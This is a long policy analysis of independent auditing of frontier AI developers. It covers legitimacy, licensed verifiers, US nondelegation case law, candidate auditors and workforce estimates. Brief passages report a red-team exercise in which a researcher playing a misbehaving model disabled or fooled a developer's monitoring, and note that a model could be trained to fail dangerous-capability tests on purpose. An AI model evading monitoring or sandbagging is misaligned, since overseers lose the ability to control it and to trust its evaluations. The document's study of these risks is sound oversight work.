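The UK government gives several reasons for going slowly. Setting up a regulated professional body at once "may be premature". Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and could make the method harder to replace when a better one appears. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, which certifies the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. On that timetable, the chemistry test in Lind's certified method might be obsolete before she could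 use it. A poor standard could be worse than none, because the hospital would trust it.

The argument for auditing before the methods are reliable is that the science will not mature unless people use those methods and find out which ones fail. The Frontier Model Forum wants the science, practice and tools of evaluation to advance alongside longer-term standards. Much of what evaluators know about scoring errors and sensitivity to prompts comes from outsiders repeating developers' tests.

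This reply is right about how evaluators learn, but it assumes that they can see one another's results. Most evaluators work under private contracts, and the forum says that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Even many audits would teach the field very little if they were confidential and in different formats. The forum's members are also the companies that a strict standard would bind, and they might be content for the learning period to last a long time.

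However, much of a standard does not depend on settled science. It could already require Lind to record the exact version and settings of the system she tested, to write down before testing what would count as failure, and to confirm that the public uses the same version. It could also require her to keep enough detail for another team to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend all of these. But a pass mark for help with chemical weapons could be badly wrong if it were fixed now, because experts disagree about what the tests measure.

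Tests with planted faults could also start before that disagreement ends. The organiser knows that it removed a log or disabled a filter, so it can mark the answers without an agreed threshold for danger. Published results would show which methods find which faults, giving people who want to wait some of the evidence they are waiting for.

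## By what authority a private body may judge public risk

Suppose Lind has no ties to Tarn, and her team found 19 of the 20 planted faults in its last proficiency test. She concludes that Heron is safe enough to release. Someone who has never used Heron, but could die in an attack planned with its help, might accept that she is honest and skilled and still ask why she gets to decide. This is a question about legitimacy, meaning how good a claim a body has to make judgements that other people must live with, including those who disagree.

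### Where legitimacy can come from

At least five things can support such a claim, and a body can have one of them while lacking another.

| Source | What it consists of | A body that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | An elected government gave the body its task and can take it back | A state laboratory whose staff know little about AI lacks expertise |
| Expertise | The body is more likely than others to be right | A skilled research group that nobody asked to judge lacks delegation |
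| Fair and open procedure | The body publishes its rules, gives reasons and hears objections | An open tribunal with no seats for the public may lack voice |
| Voice | People at risk can influence the standard | A citizens' panel that developers ignore lacks acceptance |
| Acceptance | Those whom the body judges treat its decisions as binding | An industry board that meets in private lacks open procedure |

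Acceptance alone is weak support for a private body's authority. The companies that signed the White House accord might readily accept their auditors' findings because they had chosen undemanding auditors.

Expertise supports some judgements better than others. A chemist can judge better than the hospital whether Heron's answers would help someone make a weapon, but her training doesn't give her special authority to decide how many deaths the public should risk for a useful product. Delegation and voice matter more than expertise for that decision. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyses an early version of California's verification law, cites a principle from the advocacy group TechEquity that people affected by AI must have "agency to shape the technology".

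### Applying a standard and setting one

If a law failed any model that gave usable help on more than ten of 200 specified tasks, Lind would only have to apply it. If she counted nine, she would report a pass. If the law instead required dangerous help to be "acceptably low", she would have to choose the limit, and so would set part of the standard herself.

Someone always has to fill in a vague term, and it may be the company, as when Facebook defined "timely" for its own audit.

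The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee, would create two kinds of outside review. Large developers would hire auditors to check that they follow their own published safety frameworks. The very largest would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the auditor to a professor who glances at an essay to see whether it answers the question, and the verifier to one who weighs its arguments. The verifier needs a stronger claim to legitimacy because the result depends partly on its own opinion of what is good enough.

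### The "acceptable levels" test

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

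Suppose Lind expects Heron to bring benefits worth $4 billion next year. The only catastrophe she considers is an attack that would kill a million people, and she treats each death as a loss of $10 million. The benefits then outweigh the risk as long as she expects fewer than 400 deaths on average, so Heron passes if the chance of the attack is below 400 in a million, or 1 in 2,500. The table shows how this limit changes if she chooses differently.

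| Lind's choice | Heron passes if the yearly chance of the attack is below |
|---|---|
| Count all $4 billion of benefits and $10 million per death | 1 in 2,500 |
| Leave out Tarn's own profit, which is half of the benefits | 1 in 5,000 |
| Treat a death in a mass attack as five times as bad | 1 in 12,500 |
| Count only what Heron adds to models already on sale, a tenth of the benefits | 1 in 25,000 |
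| Make all three changes | 1 in 250,000 |

The strictest limit is a hundred times lower than the most lenient, though Lind has learned nothing new about Heron. None of these choices depends on chemistry or machine learning. She must also estimate the chance of the attack, and competent experts might disagree about that by a factor of a hundred too.

The definition already contains other judgements. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents might never count as a catastrophic risk. The test also compares total benefits with total risk, regardless of whether the people who benefit are the ones in danger.

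The definition also does not require a developer to take every cheap precaution. If the chance of the attack were 1 in 5,000, Lind would expect 200 deaths on average, a loss of $2 billion, and Heron would pass under her first set of choices. Tarn could then decline to install a $10 million filter that would halve the risk. British workplace safety law is stricter in this respect because it requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

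Different verifiers could turn the bill's wording into very different standards, although Fathom praises it for setting "one public standard". The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could prevent this, because the official would write minimum requirements for assessments and could license a verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate. If the requirements specified which benefits count and how to weigh deaths, Lind would mostly be applying a public standard. Otherwise, Tarn could compare the licensed verifiers' plans and hire the one with the most convenient assumptions.

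### The case for licensed private regulators

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In King's summary, the government would set objectives and licensed private regulators would compete over how best to achieve them. Ball's plan for private governance adds an incentive by giving developers who opt in protection from some lawsuits.

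The argument begins with the speed of the technology, which King expects to make technical criteria written into law today misguided or irrelevant. He adds that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate, because customers will customise it. He is probably right, but this is only an argument against putting technical detail in statutes. A public agency can change its rules without a new statute, and under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year.

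Supporters also argue that private bodies can attract the necessary experts. Freedman and Hadfield (2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*) say that METR, Apollo Research, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that a law requiring verification would reward them for using it. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the outcome. A government could hire some of the same people if it paid enough, and it would need experts anyway to judge verifiers' plans. King himself wants Congress to invest heavily in the government's own testing centre, which an earlier draft of the bill would have given $100 million a year.

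The next premise is that the government can decide the outcome and leave only the methods to private regulators. This works for factory smoke, where the government can set a limit in milligrams and let companies compete to measure it. It works much less well for catastrophic risk, because choosing how to measure the outcome includes deciding how much risk to accept. This premise is the weakest part of the argument unless the government also decides how to weigh benefits against deaths.

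Competition is supposed to make the private regulators better. King writes that no developer wants a verifier that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a verifier can also be quick and cheap by doing very little, as some of Gujarat's auditors probably were.

Finally, the government can withdraw a bad verifier's licence, but this works only if officials find out that the verifier is bad and are willing to act. If only three verifiers could assess the largest developers, closing one might leave several developers unable to comply with the law. The government might then keep a poor verifier in business for the same reasons it rescues a large bank.

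The California Senate Judiciary Committee found several weaknesses in the March 2025 version of SB 813. The state attorney general would have judged whether a private certifier was independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold for independence. The certifier would have audited its own independence each year, and the attorney general could not have changed the certifier's plan. The certifier could also have written a plan for one part of the AI market and then certified models in another. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

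A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees, and each of these gaps would make that easier. A captured public agency still answers to a minister or legislature, whereas voters cannot remove a private certifier's directors. Under the same early version, a developer whose model had injured someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The injured person's compensation could therefore have depended on a body she had no part in choosing.

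The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. The centre's earlier report, *Assessing AI* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025), calls for impartial assessors who work "without constraint on the scope of inquiry or characterization of their findings". A licence does not ensure any of this. EY's contract with Meta would fail the condition on scope because it ruled out legal interpretation by the auditor, and OpenAI's influence over the structure and tone of METR's report is hard to reconcile with the condition on findings. The conditions also do not settle how much risk is acceptable, since an assessor with complete freedom of inquiry would still have to choose a row in Lind's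 table.

### What American courts let private bodies do

The US Constitution gives legislative, executive and judicial power to Congress, the president and the courts. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not hand these powers to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal producers and miners in a district set wages and hours for everyone else there. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let private parties make rules for people whose interests might be opposed to their own.

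Private bodies may still help a public agency. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) traces this rule to a 1940 case in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a federal subsidy programme. The company had to follow the Federal Communications Commission's rules, and anyone it had wronged could ask the commission to consider the matter from scratch.

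The hardest recent cases are about horse racing. In 2020 Congress empowered a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose rules on doping and safety and to investigate and punish violations. Five of its nine governors come from outside the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority but at first could not rewrite its rules. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules.

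That solved the problem with making rules but not the dispute over enforcing them. In December 2025 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld the amended law because the private authority "lacks the final say", in the words of its chief judge, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The FTC can review any punishment from scratch. The Fifth Circuit (2026) disagreed in June, holding that *Consumers' Research* did not change its earlier ruling against private enforcement. In its view, "back-end review by the FTC does not subordinate the Authority", as quoted in *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time* (2026) by the National HBPA, a horsemen's group that brought the case.

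In August 2026, both the government and the racing authority asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In December, Berry (2026) raised a separate objection in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. Berry argues that if Congress gives government power to a private body, the body's directors must go through the same appointment process as federal officers.

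For AI, much depends on what happens after Lind signs her report.

A verifier's role is easiest to justify when it only advises, because an official still makes the decision. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this approach. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk refers it to the Secretary of Commerce, and only the Secretary may restrict the model on that ground. The bill is less clear about corrective action, which it refers to a verifier "prescribing" in one place and recommending in another. If Tarn had to do what Lind prescribed before any official had considered it, Lind's advice would be closer to an order.

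The legal position of a verifier that *certifies* depends on what the certificate does. If customers are free to ignore it, Lind uses no government power. If the law bans the sale of uncertified models, her refusal to certify Heron blocks its sale. A certificate that helps a developer in court falls between these extremes, and it is easier to defend if the judge may examine the basis for it. The federal doctrine would not apply in the same way to a state's scheme, which would mainly have to satisfy the state's own constitution and the federal guarantee of due process.

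A private body that can block a model on its own authority faces the greatest legal risk. Such a power might survive in the Sixth Circuit if an agency set the rules, could suspend the order and could decide the case again. In the Fifth Circuit, later agency review would probably not save it. The Sixth Circuit held only that the racing law is not invalid on its face, so particular uses of the law can still be challenged there.

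The reviewing agency also has to be able to reach its own judgement. The Department of Justice gives the example of a jockey accused of striking a horse too often. The racing authority watches a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. Lind's judgement of Heron would be harder to review, because an official would need the same access and skills as for a back-check. An agency without these would have the final say in law but would in practice accept whatever Lind told it.

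The vagueness of "acceptable levels" is probably a smaller constitutional problem. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle", and courts have accepted very broad ones. The Supreme Court has since declined a chance to change that test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. *Carter* would matter more if Congress bound smaller rivals to the standards that the accord's six signatories are writing for themselves and didn't let an agency revise them.

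### A verifier distrusted for its beliefs

Suppose the government licenses Lind's firm, and a newspaper reports that most of her team believe AI could wipe out humanity. Tarn says such people will never give it a fair hearing. Critics have made a similar complaint about METR because of its staff's links to effective altruism.

The firm has lost some acceptance, but it still has its licence and skills. Whether the complaint should count against a finding depends on what Lind has judged. Her beliefs matter little to a finding that Tarn skipped four of its 40 chemistry tests, since anyone with access to the logs can check it. They matter much more to a finding that Heron's risks outweigh its benefits, because Heron could fail solely because she thinks an attack is ten times as likely as most experts do.

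Conversely, a verifier who expects AI to cure most diseases may overestimate its benefits. Excluding everyone with strong views about AI would leave few people who have thought much about it. It would also make it easy for Tarn to get rid of a strict verifier by accusing her of extremism.

Lind could instead publish the probability at which her conclusion would change. If Heron passes at any chance of attack below 1 in 2,500 and her own estimate is 1 in 1,000, readers can see how far her pessimism affected the result. The government could also ask a second verifier with a different outlook to estimate the same probability independently. Both steps would reduce people's need to trust Lind, even if they trusted her no more than before.

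### A framework kept secret by the government

The White House framework of August 2026 has the opposite problem, because its authority comes from an elected president but the public cannot see it. An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing frontier models before release. Companies that chose to take part would give the government a model up to 30 days early. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would show it only to selected companies.

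Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the rules were kept secret for national security, to avoid outside comment or for some other reason.

The framework has delegated authority and perhaps expertise, and the companies that take part presumably accept it. But its procedure is not open, and people at risk have no voice in it. Secrecy also weakens the delegation, because voters cannot hold a president responsible for a standard they have never seen. The order says the process is not a licence, but companies had reason to take it seriously. In June the government had used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and then worked with the company on security before the models returned.

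Some secrecy is reasonable, partly because Tarn could train Heron to fail the chemistry questions on purpose if it saw them in advance. But the government could keep the questions secret and still say which dangers it tests for, who decides whether a result is acceptable and what happens after a bad one, just as an examiner can publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal without revealing the questions. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to make regulations through the ordinary federal process, in which an agency normally publishes a draft and invites comments from anyone, including people who will never use Heron.

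## Where the people and institutions could come from

If Tarn had signed the White House accord, it would have until 31 December to hire an auditor. Several kinds of organisation could apply, but none has yet done the whole job at a frontier developer.

### Non-profit evaluators

METR is the best known of the specialists. It lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. Almost all its money comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026, so money is probably not its main constraint, but staffing may be. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, has written that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff.

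METR published about a dozen assessments of particular companies and models in 2026, and they vary greatly in depth. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a larger study that drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For that study, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort.

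By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence of METR's independence in fact, although outsiders cannot check the redacted material.

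METR is open about its dependence on good relations with companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that these relations affected the study's design, which offered companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also a valuable target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its public-model accounts in March and probed its systems in May, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

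An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR never meant to say it had audited anything. If METR started signing audits, it could face claims for damages that $71 million would not cover.

Apollo Research is smaller, and Brundage and colleagues put it at 15 to 20 people in January 2026. It began with a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, and it charges for evaluations. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo sent six people to OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether anyone would detect a model that was working against its developers. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring tools, Apollo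 would be judging the monitoring of its own customer.

The other specialists mostly have one subject each. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce studies models' behaviour and inner workings. Some research groups have commercial ties that METR avoids. For example, Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists Google among the group's sources of money.

### What access the evaluators get

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, however, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, and each needs OpenAI's approval. They may not publish results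 about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. The company responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

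Apollo may talk to approved employees, but it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, if an engineer told Lind that Tarn had skipped the chemistry tests, Lind would have to find the gap in the logs herself or ask Tarn to confirm it. If Tarn refused to confirm it, she could report the refusal. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), OpenAI's limits may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

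Giving auditors more access brings a different danger, cultural capture. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that giving them desks among the staff is "an absolute recipe" for it.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest known evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that it has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, more people than METR and Apollo employed in total. It tests models before release and publishes more about its methods than other governments do. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep technical experts, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. The institute shows that at least one government can hire and keep them. But it has no power to demand access from an American company, and Americans at risk from Heron cannot vote out the ministers responsible for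 it.

The American centre, CAISI, has a stronger claim to act for the American public but substantially fewer resources. It has agreements with developers and has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Axios reports that one of its directors, a former Anthropic employee, lost the post after four days. A developer's auditor would need more secure tenure.

The European AI Office has legal authority over developers but relies on outsiders for some of its work. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards. Founders Pledge gave the non-profit FAR.AI $500,000, partly to fund tests that FAR.AI is developing for the office to check whether models manipulate people.

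A British or American institute is unlikely to sign a private audit that investors could sue over. Such institutes may be better used to test the most dangerous AI abilities and re-check private auditors' work.

### Accountants, consultants and security firms

The large accountancy firms have thousands of trained staff, offices in most countries, professional insurance and enough money to pay substantial damages, all of which METR lacks. They have already audited online platforms under Europe's Digital Services Act. They know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, but they have published little evidence that they can test a frontier model. They also sell a great deal of work other than auditing. Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting ($27 million) than for auditing ($25 million).

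The profession has begun to bring in technical testing from outside. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the insurer AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy, with AIUC's certificate for AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but concedes that experience in auditing controls does not qualify anyone to assess every part of an AI system. The joint service is for AI agents, and the hospital would not learn from it what happened while Tarn was training Heron.

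Accenture is making the largest investment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. If the money arrives, it could pay to train more evaluators than exist today. Many of them would then have trained in a programme partly funded by a developer, at a firm that other clients hire to install AI.

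Security testing is the most mature of these trades. Companies have long paid testers to try to break into their systems, and some frontier developers already use conventional security auditors. Specialists such as Irregular also test models' hacking abilities. Brundage and colleagues find that outsiders do much less checking of problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights.

### Universities and insurers

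Universities have experts in chemistry, biology, statistics and law, and a professor with a permanent post can criticise Tarn without losing their salary. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard was a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum. There is little funding for this work, and some of it comes from developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that developers and philanthropies set up in 2023. The fund paid for work at the universities of Illinois and Toronto, among others.

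A university would be an awkward choice for lead auditor because academics need to publish, students leave when they graduate, and few departments could keep Heron's weights secure. But universities could repeat a sample of another auditor's tests, much as people from engineering colleges re-checked readings in Gujarat.

Insurers have the money to pay out if a judgement proves wrong, but they have few people who can test a frontier model. They would mostly hire evaluators, which would raise demand for them without much increasing the supply.

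### Rival developers as reviewers

The people best able to examine Heron, apart from Tarn's own staff, work for Tarn's competitors. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. The exercise showed that rivals could test each other's models and criticise them in public. Neither company examined the other's records, security or management, where an audit would find skipped tests.

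Confidentiality would make a deeper review by a rival's engineers difficult. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The incentives are also poor. If Tarn reviews a rival this year and the rival reviews Tarn next year, both may go easy. If they are competing for the same customers, each may exaggerate the other's faults. Arranging the companies in a circle, so that no company reviews its own reviewer, would make direct retaliation harder but would not end the rivalry.

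American nuclear operators have made peer review work for decades. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, and its ratings influence what operators pay for insurance. But power plants compete much less directly than AI developers do, and a federal regulator that can close plants also inspects them. Peer review of AI could add expertise to an outside audit but would be a weak replacement for one.

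### AVERI and other new bodies

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards and promote policies that would lead to audits. AVERI does not conduct audits itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Its funders include AIUC, which sells AI insurance, Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Because AVERI makes no audit findings, these interests can't bias one about Heron, but they could influence the standards it recommends to others.

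Brundage expects existing firms or start-ups to do the audits, perhaps with teams drawn from an accountancy firm, a security tester, a safety non-profit and a university. Such a team would suit Tarn's audit fairly well, because the accountancy firm could sign the report and accept liability while specialists tested Heron. The firm's partners would then be legally responsible for findings about chemistry they didn't understand, so they would want to check the specialists' competence first.

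### The candidates compared

The ratings below are rough judgements from the facts above. They describe each candidate as it stands in December 2026, under voluntary access.

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Legitimacy | Could it pay damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Medium: METR takes no fee, but developers control access | High on models; low on auditing whole companies | Medium: they publish their limits, but no public body chose them | Hardly |
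| UK AI Security Institute | Medium: no client, but access is voluntary and ministers have their own aims | High: the largest technical staff | Medium: an elected government created it, though not that of most developers | The state could, but is unlikely to accept the risk |
| US CAISI | Low to medium: recent political pressure and turnover | Medium: fewer resources | Medium: public authority, but partly secret rules | As above |
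| Accountancy firms | Low to medium: clients pay, and may buy other services | High on procedures; unproven on models | Medium: a regulated profession, but not for AI | Yes |
| Consultancies | Low: they profit when clients adopt AI | Medium: technical staff, short record | Low: the developer chose them | Yes, if large |
| Security and certification firms | Low to medium: clients pay | High on ordinary security; narrow elsewhere | Medium: accreditation covers part of the work | Some could |
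| Universities | Medium to high: secure posts, some industry money | Medium: deep knowledge, little audit experience | Medium: open methods, no public mandate | Some could, but would probably refuse |
| Insurers | Medium: they want the truth about losses they cover | Low: they would hire testers | Low: they answer to owners and customers | Yes, within limits |
| Rival developers | Low: they gain from leniency or from exaggeration | High on models | Low: nobody at risk chose them | Yes |
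| New bodies | Unknown: depends on who funds them | Unknown: no record | Unknown: depends on the law | Not at first |

No candidate rates high in every column, and those with the most money to lose mostly have the strongest commercial ties. This favours mixed teams chosen by someone other than Tarn.

### Supply and demand

Gyges says that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly. Whether the whole field has too few depends on how many companies need audits and how much work each one takes, and nobody has published good figures for either. The estimate here rests on four assumptions:

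- The accord covers six companies. Laws and bills could reach about 15, if they also caught Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and half a dozen Chinese developers.
- A full audit needs four teams of six people for four months, covering dangerous abilities, the model's behaviour, security and management. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI suggests the size and length of one team's work. The total is 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 person-months, or eight person-years.
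- A separate team repeats a fifth of the work, so the total rises by 20%.
- Staff spend two-thirds of their time on audits and the rest on training and new methods, so the number of staff is 1.5 times the person-years.

One audit a year at each of the six companies would then need 6 × 8 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 86 people. About half would be specialists, on the teams for dangerous abilities and model behaviour. Most of the others could come from existing security and accountancy firms.

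| Demand | Person-years before re-checks | Staff needed | Specialists among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies, one audit a year | 48 | 86 | 43 |
| Six companies, an audit every six months | 96 | 173 | 86 |
| Six companies, all four teams present all year | 144 | 259 | 130 |
| Fifteen companies, an audit every six months | 240 | 432 | 216 |

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers every six months, which is the frequency in the second and fourth rows.

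Brundage and colleagues think only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI. If that means 300, and government institutes employ 130 of them, 170 work elsewhere. Perhaps 100 of those could test models, while the others manage, raise money or work on policy. The field could just about audit the six companies twice a year if these specialists did nothing else, but it could not keep permanent teams in all six or audit 15 companies that often.

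The estimate of eight person-years for a full audit is the weakest number. If an audit took only four, the scenario in the last row would require 108 specialists and be nearly feasible. If it took 16, auditing six companies even once a year would occupy 86 of the 100 specialists. AI tools could save much of the labour, though auditors who rely on a developer's own model may miss the same problems the model does.

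Money looks like a smaller obstacle. AVERI's budget of $13 million for 28 person-years is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 432 people in the last row would cost about $200 million a year. Anthropic alone has promised that much ($1 billion over five years), so a levy on 15 developers could raise it.

A shortage of assessors can also weaken the law. The EU's code of practice asks developers who sign it to get independent outside evaluations, but only as far as they can find qualified assessors. Tarn could therefore escape the requirement if nobody had trained enough of them.

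### How fire and shipping got their inspectors

Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where insurers worried that the electrical exhibits would start a fire. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring, and in 1894 local insurers paid for a small laboratory. It published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903. Inspectors began visiting factories to check labelled products in 1906, so the full system of testing, standards and inspections took about 12 years to build.

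Ship inspection took far longer to develop. Marine underwriters who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society in 1760 to record the condition of ships, and a few years later it issued a register that graded each hull with a letter. Near the end of the century, the underwriters changed the grading in a way that favoured ships built on the Thames, and angry shipowners started their own register in 1799. The two competed until both were almost bankrupt, then merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, with merchants, owners and underwriters on its committee. It published its first rules for surveying ships that year, 74 years after the society began.

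AI oversight has recruited people faster than ship or fire inspection did. The UK's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and had 100 technical staff within about two years. Agreement on grades took the longest in shipping, because the people who wrote them had not listened to the shipowners whose vessels they graded. In both trades, inspectors worked for years without published standards, which supports starting AI audits now. But fires and shipwrecks were common enough to show insurers which inspections had failed, and AI catastrophes may be too rare for that.

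## What makes a duty enforceable, and which duties AI laws impose on auditors

A team of accountants, security testers and chemists could examine Tarn well and still leave out a finding that Tarn disliked. A duty to report everything important would discourage this only if the team faced consequences for breaking it. Several American laws and one federal bill set duties for AI auditors, but almost all their fines apply to developers.

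### The five parts of an enforceable duty

To find out whether Lind has an enforceable duty to report what she finds, the hospital group would need to ask five questions.

1. *Who bears the duty?* A rule that "the audit must be independent" does not settle whether Lind, her firm or Tarn is at fault when it isn't.
2. *To whom does she owe it?* That person can usually complain about a breach, or forgive it. If Lind owed the duty only to Tarn, Tarn could forgive her for hiding Tarn's own failings.
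3. *What is the standard?* It is fairly easy to prove that Lind broke a rule to report every promised test that Tarn skipped. It is much harder to prove that she failed to "act with integrity".
4. *How would a breach come to light?* Someone outside her firm has to see her working papers, repeat her tests or hear from a colleague.
5. *Who can impose a sanction, and what is it?* A regulator might fine her firm or take away its licence, or a court might award damages.

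If one part is missing, strengthening the others may not help much. A $10 million fine for false reports would hardly worry Lind if nobody could see her papers.

### What a code or pledge lacks

The White House accord clearly assigns its duties to the six companies that signed it. It sets part of a standard, but the companies will write the details themselves. Their board committees might notice a breach, but nobody can impose a sanction. The accord puts no duty on the auditors.

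A professional code can at least address auditors directly. The British consortium is preparing a voluntary code of ethics that will presumably tell them how to behave. But unless someone can inspect auditors' work and discipline them, Lind's firm could ignore the code, or never adopt it, and keep its clients.

Legislators can make a pledge enforceable by attaching a penalty to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does this for developers' safety policies. From 2028, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state can fine the developer if it doesn't. Tarn's promise to run 40 chemistry tests would then be a legal duty. Tarn would still control much of the standard, because it could reduce the promise to 20 tests as long as it published the new version and a justification within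 30 days.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Some of the act's duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, apply to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit requirement applies only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has met the act's requirements on safety frameworks and public reports.

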